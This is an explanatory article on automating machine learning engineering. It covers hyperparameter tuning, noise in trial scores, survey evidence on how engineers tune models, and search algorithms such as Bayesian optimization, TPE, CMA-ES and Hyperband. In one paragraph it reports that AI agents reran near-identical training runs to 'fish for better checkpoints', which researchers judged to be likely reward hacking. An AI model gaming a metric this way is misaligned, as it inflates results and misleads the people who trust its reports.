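# Automating machine learning engineering: can AI systems take over tuning and model design?

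## What is tuned and designed when a model is built

In machine learning, a program's behavior comes from examples instead of rules that a programmer writes. An engineer supplies data and a network of simple arithmetic operations, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs fit the data. Someone still has to choose how large the network is, how its parts connect, how fast its numbers may change and when to stop training. Engineers have long made these choices by trying a value, waiting for the result and trying another. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software makes some of them by search. More recently, engineers have begun to hand them to agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools for editing code, starting training runs and reading the results.

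The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of method. In *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) report that automatic tuning raised the win rate of the Go program AlphaGo from 50% to 66.5% against a copy with baseline settings. In another of their examples, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, judged whether product reviews were favorable with 91.56% accuracy after a search over seven settings. Two neural networks of a kind that was then state of the art scored 91.58% and 92.22%.

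### A small image classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) describes a family of networks that classify these photographs, called residual networks or ResNets, in which shortcut connections carry a signal past groups of layers. The 20-layer version has about 270,000 weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

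Training goes in steps. At each one the procedure takes a batch of images, measures how wrong the network's answers are (the loss), and computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the weights would have to move for the loss to rise fastest. Then it moves the weights a little the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the length of each step, and the batch size is the number of images used to compute each gradient. Both are hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training. The ResNet team used batches of 128 and a starting learning rate of 0.1, divided the rate by 10 after 32,000 steps and again after 48,000, and stopped at 64,000 steps, or more than 160 passes through the training images. Depth is also chosen in advance, but it is part of the architecture, which covers the layers a network has, their sizes and how they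 connect.

A trial is one training run with one choice of settings, ending in a score. The score cannot come from the images the network trained on. A ResNet with 1,202 layers got its training error below 0.1% but misclassified 7.93% of the test images, while a 110-layer network with less than a tenth of the weights misclassified 6.43%. The larger network had fitted accidental patterns in the training data. Engineers therefore hold some data back from training and compare trials by their scores on that data, called validation scores. The ResNet team held back 5,000 training images this way when it chose its training schedule.

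A search space is the set of settings that a search may try, and even a modest one takes many trials. *On residual network depth* (2025) used fifty runs to choose the learning rate for a single network depth, with five runs at each of ten rates from 1/1024 to 1/2.

### Tuning as two nested problems

Write λ for the list of hyperparameters, Λ for the search space and w for the weights. Training solves an inner problem, and tuning solves an outer one around it:

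inner: w∗(λ) = the weights w that minimize the training loss under settings λ

outer: choose λ in Λ to minimize the validation loss of w∗(λ)

*Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues, 2018) treats tuning in this form, which mathematicians call a bilevel problem. The two levels cannot be merged into one. For example, many training losses include a penalty on large weights to stop the network from fitting chance patterns in the training data, and the strength of the penalty is a hyperparameter. If a program minimized the training loss over weights and penalty strength together, it would set the penalty as low as the search space allowed, whatever the data, and the penalty would no longer serve its purpose.

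The outer problem is hard first because the engineer has to train a network to learn the validation loss at a single λ. Training a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 takes more than two hours on one common type of rented cloud machine, according to the 2024 monograph by Franceschi and colleagues. Trying every combination of ten learning rates, four batch sizes and five depths once would take 200 runs, or about 17 days on that machine. For a large language model, a single trial can cost more money than most laboratories have.

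Settings also interact, so an engineer cannot safely tune them one at a time. A learning rate of 0.1 suited ResNets of 20 to 56 layers but was slightly too large to start training at 110 layers, so the team ran the first 400 or so steps at 0.01 before returning to 0.1. The interaction was mild in this case, since skipping this warm-up delayed training by several passes through the data but led to a similar final accuracy. Some settings exist only when others take certain values. For example, the width of the eighth layer can be set only if the network has at least eight layers.

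Training can adjust millions of weights because the gradient gives a direction for all of them at once. The outer problem usually has no such gradient to follow. Depth is a whole number, with no slope between 20 and 21, and the validation loss depends on a learning rate only through thousands of training steps. For continuous settings, Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues analyze a method that replaces the inner minimum with the result of a fixed number of training steps and differentiates back through all of them. This makes it possible to tune as many hyperparameters as there are weights. But their proof that the approximation converges to the true answer assumes that each λ has exactly one best set of weights, and neural networks in general do not satisfy that. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists the same limitation and adds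 that training seldom reaches the inner minimum at all. Most tuning therefore treats training as a black box and relies on search algorithms that use only the scores.

### The best of many noisy trials

Those scores are noisy. A number called the seed determines each run's random starting weights and the random order of its training images. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 10,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard notes that a gap as large as that range between two methods would count as an argument for publication.

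Suppose an engineer tries N equally good settings and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the winner will on average appear better than the rest by a multiple of σ that depends only on N. The right-hand column gives this gap in points of accuracy for σ = 0.15, a realistic value for a well-trained CIFAR-10 network.

| Equally good trials | Expected lead of the best | Lead if σ = 0.15 points |
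|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03σ | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.23 |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 0.27 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 3.85σ | 0.58 |

This is selection on noise, where the winner looks better than it is because it was picked for its score. Published runs closely match the expected size of this effect. The ResNet team trained its 110-layer network five times, with a mean error of 6.61% and a standard deviation of 0.16. The best of five runs should be 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, at 6.42%, and the team's best was 6.43%. The expected maximum for Picard's 10,000 seeds is 90.91%, slightly above the actual maximum.

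In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained one CIFAR-10 configuration 60,000 times to test whether the runs that score highest are really better networks. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and some seeds passed 95%. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average for all runs on the other half by only 0.02 points, so an engineer who kept the luckiest seed would have gained almost nothing on new images.

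The finding has limits. Jordan saw real differences between runs when training was short and when the language model BERT-Large was fine-tuned (trained further on new data). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that fine-tuning runs differed about twice as much as the ±3.4 points of sampling error that a 1,000-question benchmark implies, which suggests that some of those models were truly better. σ is often unknown for large models. *ReScraper* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning web text, trained a language model of 400 million weights with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.0039 around a mean benchmark score of 0.154, but did not do this for its larger models because of the cost.

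In a real search the settings do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula from animal breeding to calculate how much. If true quality varies among the candidates with standard deviation s, and measurement adds independent noise with standard deviation e, the genuine share is s²/(s² + e²) on average. Half of the lead is genuine when s equals e, but only a tenth when s is a third of e. In a first sweep over learning rates, most of the lead is probably genuine, because bad rates give much worse results. The genuine share falls late in a search, when the remaining candidates are close in quality.

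### Why a last, untouched test set

The winner's validation score overstates its performance, so an unbiased estimate requires data that played no part in the choice. Usually, training data are used to set the weights, validation data to choose the hyperparameters, and test data for one measurement at the end. Once someone uses the test data to make a choice, they no longer provide an unbiased estimate. The ResNet team chose its training schedule using held-back training images but compared depths on the test images, and its headline error of 6.43% is the best of five runs. The mean error of 6.61% is still lower than the 56-layer network's 6.97%, so the results still favor greater depth, but by a smaller margin.

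Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, report a worse case from their own work. Their AutoML program Orcetra seemed to beat two established rivals, winning on 57.1% of 513 datasets with a budget of 60 seconds each. But it had scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best, while the rivals used the test data only once. It had also exceeded its time budget, taking a median of 120 seconds. Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults and reran 143 datasets. On these, Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its lead over either rival was no longer distinguishable from chance. In a separate like-for-like comparison, peeking at the test data accounted for only 4.8 percentage points of wins, and extra computing time accounted for most of the rest.

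In the same experiment, peeking inflated accuracy by 0.27 points, compared with the 1.30 predicted by a textbook bound. All candidates were scored on the same test rows, so an unlucky draw of hard rows lowers every score together and cannot help one candidate win. The σ in the table should therefore include only the noise that differs from trial to trial.

A test set exposes an inflated score but does not correct a bad choice of settings, which tuning sometimes makes. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalyzed the records of several large tuning studies, looking for searches that had passed over a truly better setting because a later one had a better validation score. Among searches in which tuning had found a real improvement at some point, about 60% showed no such loss, while in about 10% the final choice was worse than the default or the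 first setting tried. That rate varied between studies from almost none to more than 15%.

More validation data reduces the inflation. Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scored best. When the models reused the same 16 test questions to score each version, the final score overstated accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, it overstated accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

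### Tuning within the whole job

Building a model involves much more than finding λ. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US government's database of occupations, divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI, a research organization, groups them into six phases, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adopts to classify what the company's own agents do:

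- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications.
- **Build:** code and datasets.
- **Run:** training and evaluation runs, the hardware under them, and the service that delivers finished models to users.
- **Analyze:** the results of experiments, the behavior of models, and outside work.
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback, status and decisions.

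Tuning involves most of these tasks. Someone designs the search space, builds the training script, runs and monitors the trials, and analyzes whether the best configuration's lead is more than noise. A search program with a fixed space automates running the trials and a small part of the analysis. Deciding whether the model is worth tuning takes research judgment, which is skill at choosing which problem to work on, which result to trust and when to give up on an approach. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. It acknowledges that the ratings are subjective and that a list based on human work could miss approaches that only machines would take.

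How much work engineers delegate can vary widely, and readers can easily misread the evidence on automation unless they distinguish three levels of delegation.

*Choosing numbers in a fixed space* is the narrowest task. A person supplies the data, the training code, the metric and the search space Λ, and software returns a λ from that space. A classical optimizer, which proposes trials by a fixed mathematical rule, can do this without a language model. Architecture search, which automates the search over network layouts, also belongs here if a person has listed the permitted parts.

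In *engineering to a given metric*, a person sets only the goal and the budget. An agent receives a dataset and a score to raise, and it must clean the data, pick a kind of model, write the code, fix the bugs and tune the result. Its search space includes anything it can program. The agent's success depends partly on its harness, the program around the language model that gives it tools, memory and rules for searching.

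*Changing how the model learns* means altering the inner problem, for instance with a new update rule or training objective that should also help on other models. The line between a setting and a method is blurred, since the step size is a number and the rule that uses it is a method. A high score on one task is no longer enough, because someone must also establish that the method is new, that it caused the gain, and that the gain is not luck. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two leading agents to invent a training method and found that both had repeated near-identical training runs, so that chance made a useless method look better. One agent described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye regard this as likely reward hacking, raising the measured score in a way that defeats the purpose of the measure.

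## Surveys of how engineers tune models and where their time goes

Software that searches a fixed set of hyperparameters has existed for more than a decade, and it automates the most repetitive part of the engineer's job. Yet surveys from 2020 and 2022 found that many engineers still tuned by hand. Surveys of working time suggest that tuning took up less of the job than people tend to assume, at least for those who work mainly with business data.

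### How many people tuned by hand

In *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) asked researchers with papers at these two leading conferences how they had run their experiments. They received replies for 35.6% of the NeurIPS papers and 48.6% of the ICLR papers. The great majority of respondents with experiments had tuned their hyperparameters, and almost half of those had done it by hand. Most of the others used grid search, which tries every combination of a few chosen values. Only 7% of the NeurIPS papers and 6% of the ICLR papers used a more advanced method such as Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past trials to pick the next one. Those two figures come from *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*, a report on a 2020 competition whose organizers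 hoped to persuade researchers to use such methods.

Authors also ran small searches, typically tuning three to five hyperparameters with fewer than 50 training runs. A grid with only three values for each of four hyperparameters needs 81 runs. Bouthillier and Varoquaux warn that so few runs bias the results, and that the four scores usually reported per model and task give little statistical power. They suspect that these numbers are low because training takes so much compute.

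More than half of the authors did not reply, and those who did were writing research papers, so the figures may not hold for engineers in companies. The survey also counted papers, not hours, so a paper counts as tuned by hand whether its author changed the learning rate twice or spent a month tuning.

In *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022) asked 71 practitioners, reached by email and social media, a different question: which methods had they ever used, and for what purpose? Manual tuning came first again, but Bayesian optimization came second, ahead of grid search and random search (which draws settings at random). Most respondents had used at least three methods, and only about 15% had used just one. The two surveys are compatible, since someone who has once tried Bayesian optimization may still tune the models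 in their next paper by hand. The respondents chose to answer a questionnaire about tuning, so they may not be typical, and only 31 of the 71 finished it. Still, their answers are evidence against the idea that people tune by hand only because they have never tried anything else.

Later evidence is thinner. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) judges that manual tuning is probably still common and often goes unreported, but it bases this on earlier literature, not a new count. The survey figures therefore describe habits from before engineers could ask an agent to run the trials, and may be well out of date.

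### Where the working hours went

Surveys give very different estimates of how much of their time data scientists spend preparing data. *The Technological Emergence of AutoML* (2022) traces one version of the popular 80% claim to a 2016 report by CrowdFlower, a company that sold data-labeling services, and compares it with later surveys that found much lower shares. *What are the Machine Learning best practices reported by practitioners* (2023) adds figures from a 2022 survey by the software company Anaconda. *Whither AutoML?* (Xin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough estimate based on interviews with 16 people who used AutoML tools at work.

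| Survey | Activities counted as data work | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdFlower, 2016 | Collecting (19%), cleaning and organizing (60%) | 79% |
| Kaggle, 2018 | Gathering (11%), cleaning (15%) | 26% |
| Anaconda, 2020 | Loading (19%), cleansing (26%) | 45% |
| Anaconda, 2022 | Preparation (22%), cleansing (17%) | 39% |
| Xin and colleagues, 2019–20 | Everything before modeling, including labeling | About 50% |

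Some of this spread comes from differences in who answered. The survey by Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, had 23,859 responses, but a fifth came from students and another 13% from software engineers. A larger share of Anaconda's 2,360 respondents in 2020 seem to have been professionals. All the figures are based on people's own estimates of their time, and the categories differ from survey to survey.

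None of these figures measures tuning alone. The closest is from Anaconda's 2022 survey, in which respondents said they spent 12% of their time training models, less than a third of the share they spent on data work. Five of the 16 people Xin and colleagues interviewed said developing models took only a fraction of their time. *Fits and Starts* (2021), an interview study of how companies use AutoML, reports that data preparation still held up the other steps. One participant described a large amount of code to prepare the data and "then a tiny bit of code for the model."

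The claim that tuning dominates the working day therefore does not hold for data scientists in these years. It may still describe part of their experience. One reason is that tuning uses more machine time than human time, so a project can wait on tuning even if nobody spends long on it. Fifty runs of the 50-layer ResNet from the previous section would occupy a single rented machine for more than four days, while the engineer might spend an hour setting them up and then turn to other work.

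Some data work is itself tuning. An engineer who tries three ways to fill in missing values and keeps the one with the best validation score has tuned a hyperparameter in three trials. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* points out that people often don't recognize such choices as tuning, so they don't think of automating them. A time survey would probably count this work as data preparation.

How engineers divide their time also depends on their employer. The production engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) spent less time on data preparation than the usual figures suggest, because separate data engineering teams did much of it. For people who develop new models, code seems to be the larger burden. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the Epoch AI report *Automation of AI R&D*, and all of them described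 engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. One estimated that debugging took about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first failed to work. Another kept a spreadsheet by hand to organize training jobs on a shared cluster. Participants mentioned tuning mainly as part of other tasks, such as adjusting the mixture of training data or watching over long runs, which one called "babysitting".

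### Why people kept tuning by hand

Hasebrook and colleagues also interviewed 20 practitioners, 14 from academia and six from industry, about why they chose one tuning method over another. Several had reasons unrelated to the final score. Some tuned by hand so they could guess what a change would do, check immediately, and learn how their model worked. Others did not want to write the extra code that a search tool needs to run on a cluster. Two academics chose grid search because Bayesian optimization was unusual in their field and they would have had to explain it in the paper. One scientist tuned by hand to avoid arguments with colleagues over shared computers.

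In the survey that followed, 97% of respondents had used tuning to improve performance, 76% to save themselves effort, and 69% to understand their model better. Respondents felt that hand tuning worked well for understanding models but badly for saving effort or computation, even though about half of those who tuned by hand had hoped it would save computation. These are respondents' perceptions, which nobody checked against actual runs.

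Some practitioners also believed that they could find good settings in fewer trials than a search program. Hasebrook and colleagues know of no hard evidence that manual tuning beats advanced methods, and several studies show the reverse in particular cases. The belief is difficult to test because experts cannot fully describe what they do. Still, it is not unreasonable, because someone who has trained ten similar networks has a good idea of where to start, while a standard search program starts with only the search space.

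*Improved Deep Learning Workflows Through Hyperparameter Optimization with Oríon* reports similar complaints from researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. They found the tools too complicated, doubted that a program would do better than they could, and lacked the computing power. Mila does not say how many people answered. In response, it worked with IBM to extend Oríon, its existing search program, which an engineer can attach to a training script by adding two lines of code and changing the command.

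This deals with the setup effort, which came from the tools rather than from tuning itself. An agent that can edit the training script can reduce that effort further by adding the two lines itself. But easier tools also make it easier to make mistakes. In Mila's own demonstration on a tiny dataset, the search picks the learning rate by test-set accuracy, the same mistake Zhang and Zhao made with Orcetra.

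The computing that tuning requires depends partly on the tool, because every method has to run trials but a better one can need fewer. Xin and colleagues heard from one AutoML user whose data had 18 million columns and whose searches kept running out of memory, and from others who had to cut down the search space by hand before a search was practical. Mila concedes that manual tuning is efficient on a small budget, because people reuse what they learned on earlier models. Hasebrook and colleagues propose that search programs let engineers enter such knowledge at the start, for example as a guess about where the best settings lie.

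### Trust and responsibility

The wish to understand a model is harder to satisfy with better software. Hasebrook and colleagues recommend that tools report which hyperparameters mattered most and which values the search tried. This would help an engineer who wants to know why one learning rate failed, but it may not help someone who has to take responsibility for the result.

Between October 2019 and March 2020, Xin and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML in their jobs. Their experience was largely good. On a five-point scale, they rated the gain in speed at 4.1 and the gain in model quality at 3.88, and two reported that development time had fallen about tenfold. One said that a team working by hand had reviewed two or three models in the time it took to examine 50 with AutoML. But for one novice, the project took longer because the tool suggested so many unfamiliar models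 to explore.

Yet six of the 16 went back to building models by hand when a project was critical. One of them used an architecture search tool and gave it the top mark for transparency because it logged every run and displayed every network. This participant still could not tell what the networks were doing and, lacking the confidence that comes from having built them, would not put them into production after one good result.

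Participants sometimes distrusted AutoML because it had failed. One participant's tool reported 94% accuracy, but the model did far worse when the team tried it, and the team eventually gave up on AutoML. Another participant had to check for leakage, where a column in the data gives away the answer, because the tool warned only of almost perfect matches. A biomedical researcher won over doubtful collaborators by also building a standard model and showing that the AutoML version did better. Such checks take time, but they protect against the inflated scores that any search produces.

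Xin and colleagues separate faults that better engineering could soon fix, such as poor support for cleaning data, from roles they think people should keep, such as supplying knowledge of the field and taking responsibility for the outcome. They conclude that complete automation is neither realistic nor desirable. The claim that it is undesirable has better support, because sixteen interviews can show what users wanted but not what software will never do. The tools in question could not write their own code to clean an unfamiliar dataset, and Xin and colleagues themselves allow that a fundamental advance might one day let software take on some of the human roles. People would still need to take responsibility, because a bank that uses a model to score loan applicants needs someone to justify the model, however well the software works.

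### What researchers expected to hand over

Owen's interviews covered a wider range of work than tuning. Each lasted an hour, and half of the eight participants had helped to develop large language models at leading companies or in major open-source projects. Asked about the next five years, all eight expected automation to concentrate on writing and debugging code, and not on forming hypotheses or interpreting results. They disagreed about how far it would go:

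- Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from a description in ordinary language.
- Four expected better assistants but little full automation.
- Two expected only modest help, and one of these called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an optimistic upper limit.

The disagreement was partly about how useful such help would be. Owen described two test tasks to the participants: changing one component of a language model and retraining it, and finding a subtle bug in GPU code. Five thought that an agent that could run well-defined experiments like the first would speed up AI research significantly, and one said it would automate 60% of their own work. Three thought it would make little difference, and one of them estimated that it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project."

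Reliability was among the most common doubts about agents. If an agent tries a new architecture and the run fails, researchers have to find out whether the idea was bad or the agent made a mistake, and that can take as long as doing the work themselves. Two participants added that researchers learn from writing the code themselves, much as Hasebrook's interviewees learned from tuning by hand. Three thought companies might prefer to use scarce computing power for experiments rather than agents.

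These were rough guesses from eight people, several of whom Owen found through professional connections. Most of them underestimated how soon AI would automate implementation. By 2026, the agents that Owen and Bye tested were writing training code and running experiments themselves, which only two of the eight had expected within five years. The agents made mistakes in judging whether a gain was more than luck, and all eight had expected analysis of results to be among the tasks that would take longer to automate. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers, reports that those at the top companies worry more about automating their own job than any other.

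## How search algorithms choose settings

A search program decides which settings to try and how long to train a model with each one. Grid search and random search fix both decisions in advance. Bayesian optimization, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator and CMA-ES use the scores of earlier trials to choose the next settings. Successive halving and Hyperband save time by stopping weak trials early.

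### Grid search and random search

In grid search, each added hyperparameter multiplies the number of trials, so seven hyperparameters with four values each need 16,384 trials. Random search instead draws each trial independently from the search space. Engineers usually draw quantities like the learning rate on a logarithmic scale, so a rate between 0.001 and 0.01 is as likely as one between 0.01 and 0.1.

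Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, argue that random search does better than grid search when only a few settings matter. Suppose an engineer can run nine trials and has two hyperparameters, of which only the learning rate affects the score. A three-by-three grid tests three learning rates, three times each, while nine random trials test nine different learning rates. An engineer who knew which setting mattered could design a better grid, but Bergstra and Bengio found that the settings that matter vary from one dataset to the next.

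To test the argument, Bergstra and Bengio trained small neural networks on eight sets of images, mostly handwritten digits and simple shapes, and compared the results with grid searches from an earlier study. When they tuned seven hyperparameters, 8 random trials matched or beat grids that averaged 100 trials. When they added several ways of preprocessing the images, many of them harmful, random search needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently. With 64 or more, it found better networks than it had without the preprocessing options. Their analysis suggested that only one to four of the seven hyperparameters mattered much on any one dataset. The learning rate mattered on every dataset, while the size of the network and the penalty on large weights mattered only on some.

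Random search also has a simple guarantee. Each draw has a 5% chance of landing in the best 5% of the search space, so the chance that at least one of N draws does is

1 − 0.95^N

With 59 random draws, the chance that at least one lands in the best 5% of settings is 95.2%. This holds for any number of hyperparameters and any pattern of scores. However, "the best 5%" is only a rank, and in a badly chosen space even those settings may be poor. Suppose a good score requires every important hyperparameter to be in the right tenth of its range. Then a 95% chance of success takes 29 draws if one hyperparameter matters, 299 if two do, and 2,995 if three do.

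Because the trials in random search are independent, an engineer can run them all at once, ignore any that crash and add more later. However, random search doesn't use the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. Bergstra and Bengio also tried it on deep belief networks, an older design with 32 hyperparameters in their setup. It matched an expert's combination of manual and grid search on four of seven datasets, did better on one and did worse on two. Bergstra and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, had already found random search unreliable for these networks, and got better results with methods that use earlier scores to choose the next trial.

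### Bayesian optimization

The statistical model in Bayesian optimization is usually a Gaussian process, which the program refits after every trial. For every untried setting it gives a bell curve of possible scores, with a mean m (the prediction) and a standard deviation u (the uncertainty). It assumes that similar settings get similar scores. One common measure of the similarity between two values a and b of a hyperparameter is

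similarity = exp(−((a − b)/l)²)

where l is a length scale that the program can estimate from the data. If l is short, the score changes quickly along that hyperparameter, so the hyperparameter matters. Bergstra and Bengio used fitted length scales in this way to work out which of their seven settings mattered.

Next, the program needs a rule for choosing a setting. The most common is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new trial would beat the best score so far, counting zero when it fails to. If b is the lowest error so far and p(y) is the predicted bell curve for the error y at a new setting, then

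expected improvement = ∫ (b − y) p(y) dy, over all y below b

For a bell curve, this works out to

expected improvement = (b − m) Φ(z) + u φ(z), with z = (b − m)/u

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. The first term favors settings with a low predicted error, and the second favors settings with high uncertainty.

Suppose an engineer has tried a learning rate of 0.1, which gave an error of 7.0%, and one of 0.001, which gave 9.0%. The model measures distance in powers of ten and has a length scale of one power of ten. Before any trials, it predicted an error of 8.0% everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1 point. This example ignores the noise between seeds. A rate of 0.32 is half a power of ten from the better trial, so their similarity is exp(−0.25), or 0.78. This lowers the predicted error at 0.32 from 8.0% to 7.21% and the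 standard deviation from 1 point to 0.63. Then z = (7.00 − 7.21)/0.63 = −0.33, and the expected improvement is −0.21 × 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.38 = 0.16 points. The table compares this with three other candidates.

| Learning rate | Predicted error | Uncertainty (points) | Chance of beating 7.0% | Expected improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.00% | 0.86 | 12% | 0.05 |
| 0.13 | 7.00% | 0.14 | 49% | 0.05 |
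| 0.32 | 7.21% | 0.63 | 37% | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 7.63% | 0.93 | 25% | 0.14 |

Of these four, the program would train at 0.32. The rate of 0.13 has the best predicted result and the best chance of improvement, but it is so close to an earlier trial that any improvement would probably be tiny.

The theory behind this method depends on the model being suitable. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) cites proofs that the average shortfall per trial shrinks toward zero for a related selection rule. It also cites an example in which poor starting assumptions slowed a Gaussian process so much that its accuracy improved only with the logarithm of the number of trials. The computation required is a smaller problem. It grows with the cube of the number of trials, so doubling the trials multiplies the work by eight, but for a few dozen trials it is negligible next to training the networks.

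### The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator

A Gaussian process predicts the score from the settings. The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE) instead models which settings tend to go with good scores. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, describes the steps:

1. Run some random trials to start.
2. Sort all trials by score and split them into a small better group and a larger worse group.
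3. Turn each group into a density over the search space by placing a small bell curve on every trial, plus a broad one over the whole space. Call the better group's density l(λ) and the worse group's g(λ).
4. Draw a batch of candidates from l, and train the one with the highest ratio l(λ)/g(λ).
5. Add the result and return to step 2.

The ratio is useful because of Bayes' rule. If the better group is a fraction γ of all trials, the chance that a new trial at λ would belong in it is

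γ l(λ) / (γ l(λ) + (1 − γ) g(λ))

which rises whenever l/g rises. The original version put 15% of trials in the better group. Where the two densities are equal, a new trial has a 15% chance of joining that group, and where l is four times g the chance is 41%.

Franceschi and colleagues describe the ratio as a stand-in for expected improvement. Watanabe points out that in TPE's simplified model, expected improvement and the probability of improvement rank settings identically. TPE therefore tends to search close to its successes, much as a rule based on the fourth column of the table would choose 0.13. The size of the better group affects how strongly it does this. On a standard mathematical test function, one rule for the split found the best region after about 500 evaluations, and another that kept the better group smaller found it after about 100. The tuning program has hyperparameters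 of its own, though people can set them once and reuse them. The only proof that TPE eventually converges applies to a variant that sometimes chooses at random, which Watanabe sets aside because real searches run for only around 200 trials.

TPE works well with settings that exist only when others take certain values, which is why its name includes "tree". It also needs relatively little computation, because the amount grows in proportion to the number of trials, as *BORE* (2021) notes in comparing it with Gaussian processes.

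### CMA-ES

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, keeps a bell-shaped cloud over the search space and moves it toward better scores. Three things define the cloud: a mean, which is the center of the search; a step size, which is its overall width; and a covariance matrix C, which is its shape and tilt. In each round the program draws a batch of candidates:

candidate = mean + step size × random draw with covariance C

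The algorithm trains a network at each candidate, ranks the candidates by score, and updates the mean, the step size and the matrix C. The new mean is a weighted average of the best candidates. For example, suppose the cloud of candidates is centered on a learning rate of 10^−2, and four candidates at 10^−1.2, 10^−1.7, 10^−2.3 and 10^−2.8 have errors of 7.1%, 7.4%, 8.3% and 9.0%. Averaging the exponents of the best two with equal weight moves the center to 10^−1.45, or about 0.035. The step size grows if the center keeps moving in the same direction, and shrinks if successive moves cancel out. The matrix C changes to stretch the cloud in the directions of the successful candidates. If high learning rates did well only with small weight penalties, the cloud would tilt so that later candidates tended to combine the two.

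These updates use only the order of the scores, so a crashed run can be given any very bad score without distorting the search. If the loss is shaped like a smooth bowl, the cloud gradually stretches along the directions in which the loss changes slowly, which makes a narrow valley easier to search. But learning the shape takes many trials, because C has 105 separate entries for 14 hyperparameters. The cloud can also shrink around a good setting and miss a better one elsewhere, and a bell curve does not suit choices with no natural order, such as which type of layer to use.

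In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) found that TPE and CMA-ES were clearly better than random search at tuning a small language model. They also point out that a person can read the state of CMA-ES directly, since its mean is a list of settings.

### Successive halving and Hyperband

All the methods so far train every network to the end, even those that look hopeless early on. Successive halving starts many settings on short runs, keeps the best fraction (often a third, despite the name) and trains those for longer. The table shows how many epochs, or passes through the training data, are needed when the search starts with 27 settings and every round trains its networks from scratch.

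| Round | Settings | Epochs each | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| All | | | 108 |

Training all 27 settings for 27 epochs each would take 729 epochs in total, nearly seven times as many as successive halving needs if surviving settings restart from scratch each round. If survivors continue from where they stopped, successive halving needs only 81 epochs.

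Whether successive halving picks the best setting depends on how quickly early scores settle. Li and colleagues show that two settings can be compared safely once each early score is certain to be within half a gap of its final score, where the gap is the difference between the two final scores. If two networks would finish at 7% and 8% error, their early scores must be within half a point of those values. Bad settings can therefore be eliminated after short runs, so successive halving uses most of its training on settings with similar final scores, which need longer runs to tell apart.

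An engineer with a fixed compute budget still has to choose between many short runs and fewer long ones, usually without knowing how soon the scores will settle. Hyperband tries several of these trade-offs in turn. With a maximum of 27 epochs per setting and a reduction factor of 3, it runs four versions of successive halving, which Li and colleagues call brackets. They start with 27 settings at 1 epoch, 12 at 3 epochs, 6 at 9 epochs, and 4 at the full 27 epochs, the last of which is ordinary random search. Together, the four brackets try 49 settings in 423 epochs, less than 16 full runs would take.

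*DEHB* (2021) notes that Hyperband is at most a constant factor slower than random search, because one of its brackets is always random search. Li and colleagues also prove that Hyperband's budget exceeds that of successive halving with the best starting number of configurations by at most logarithmic factors. But in their own experiments, the bracket with the most aggressive early stopping usually beat Hyperband as a whole. They write that they should have run that bracket alone, though they could not have known this beforehand.

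Standard Hyperband picks settings at random, so on long searches it can perform worse than methods that learn from earlier trials. An engineer can combine the two approaches, since Hyperband can take its settings from any source. *DEHB*, for example, uses an evolutionary algorithm to propose them.

### When early scores mislead

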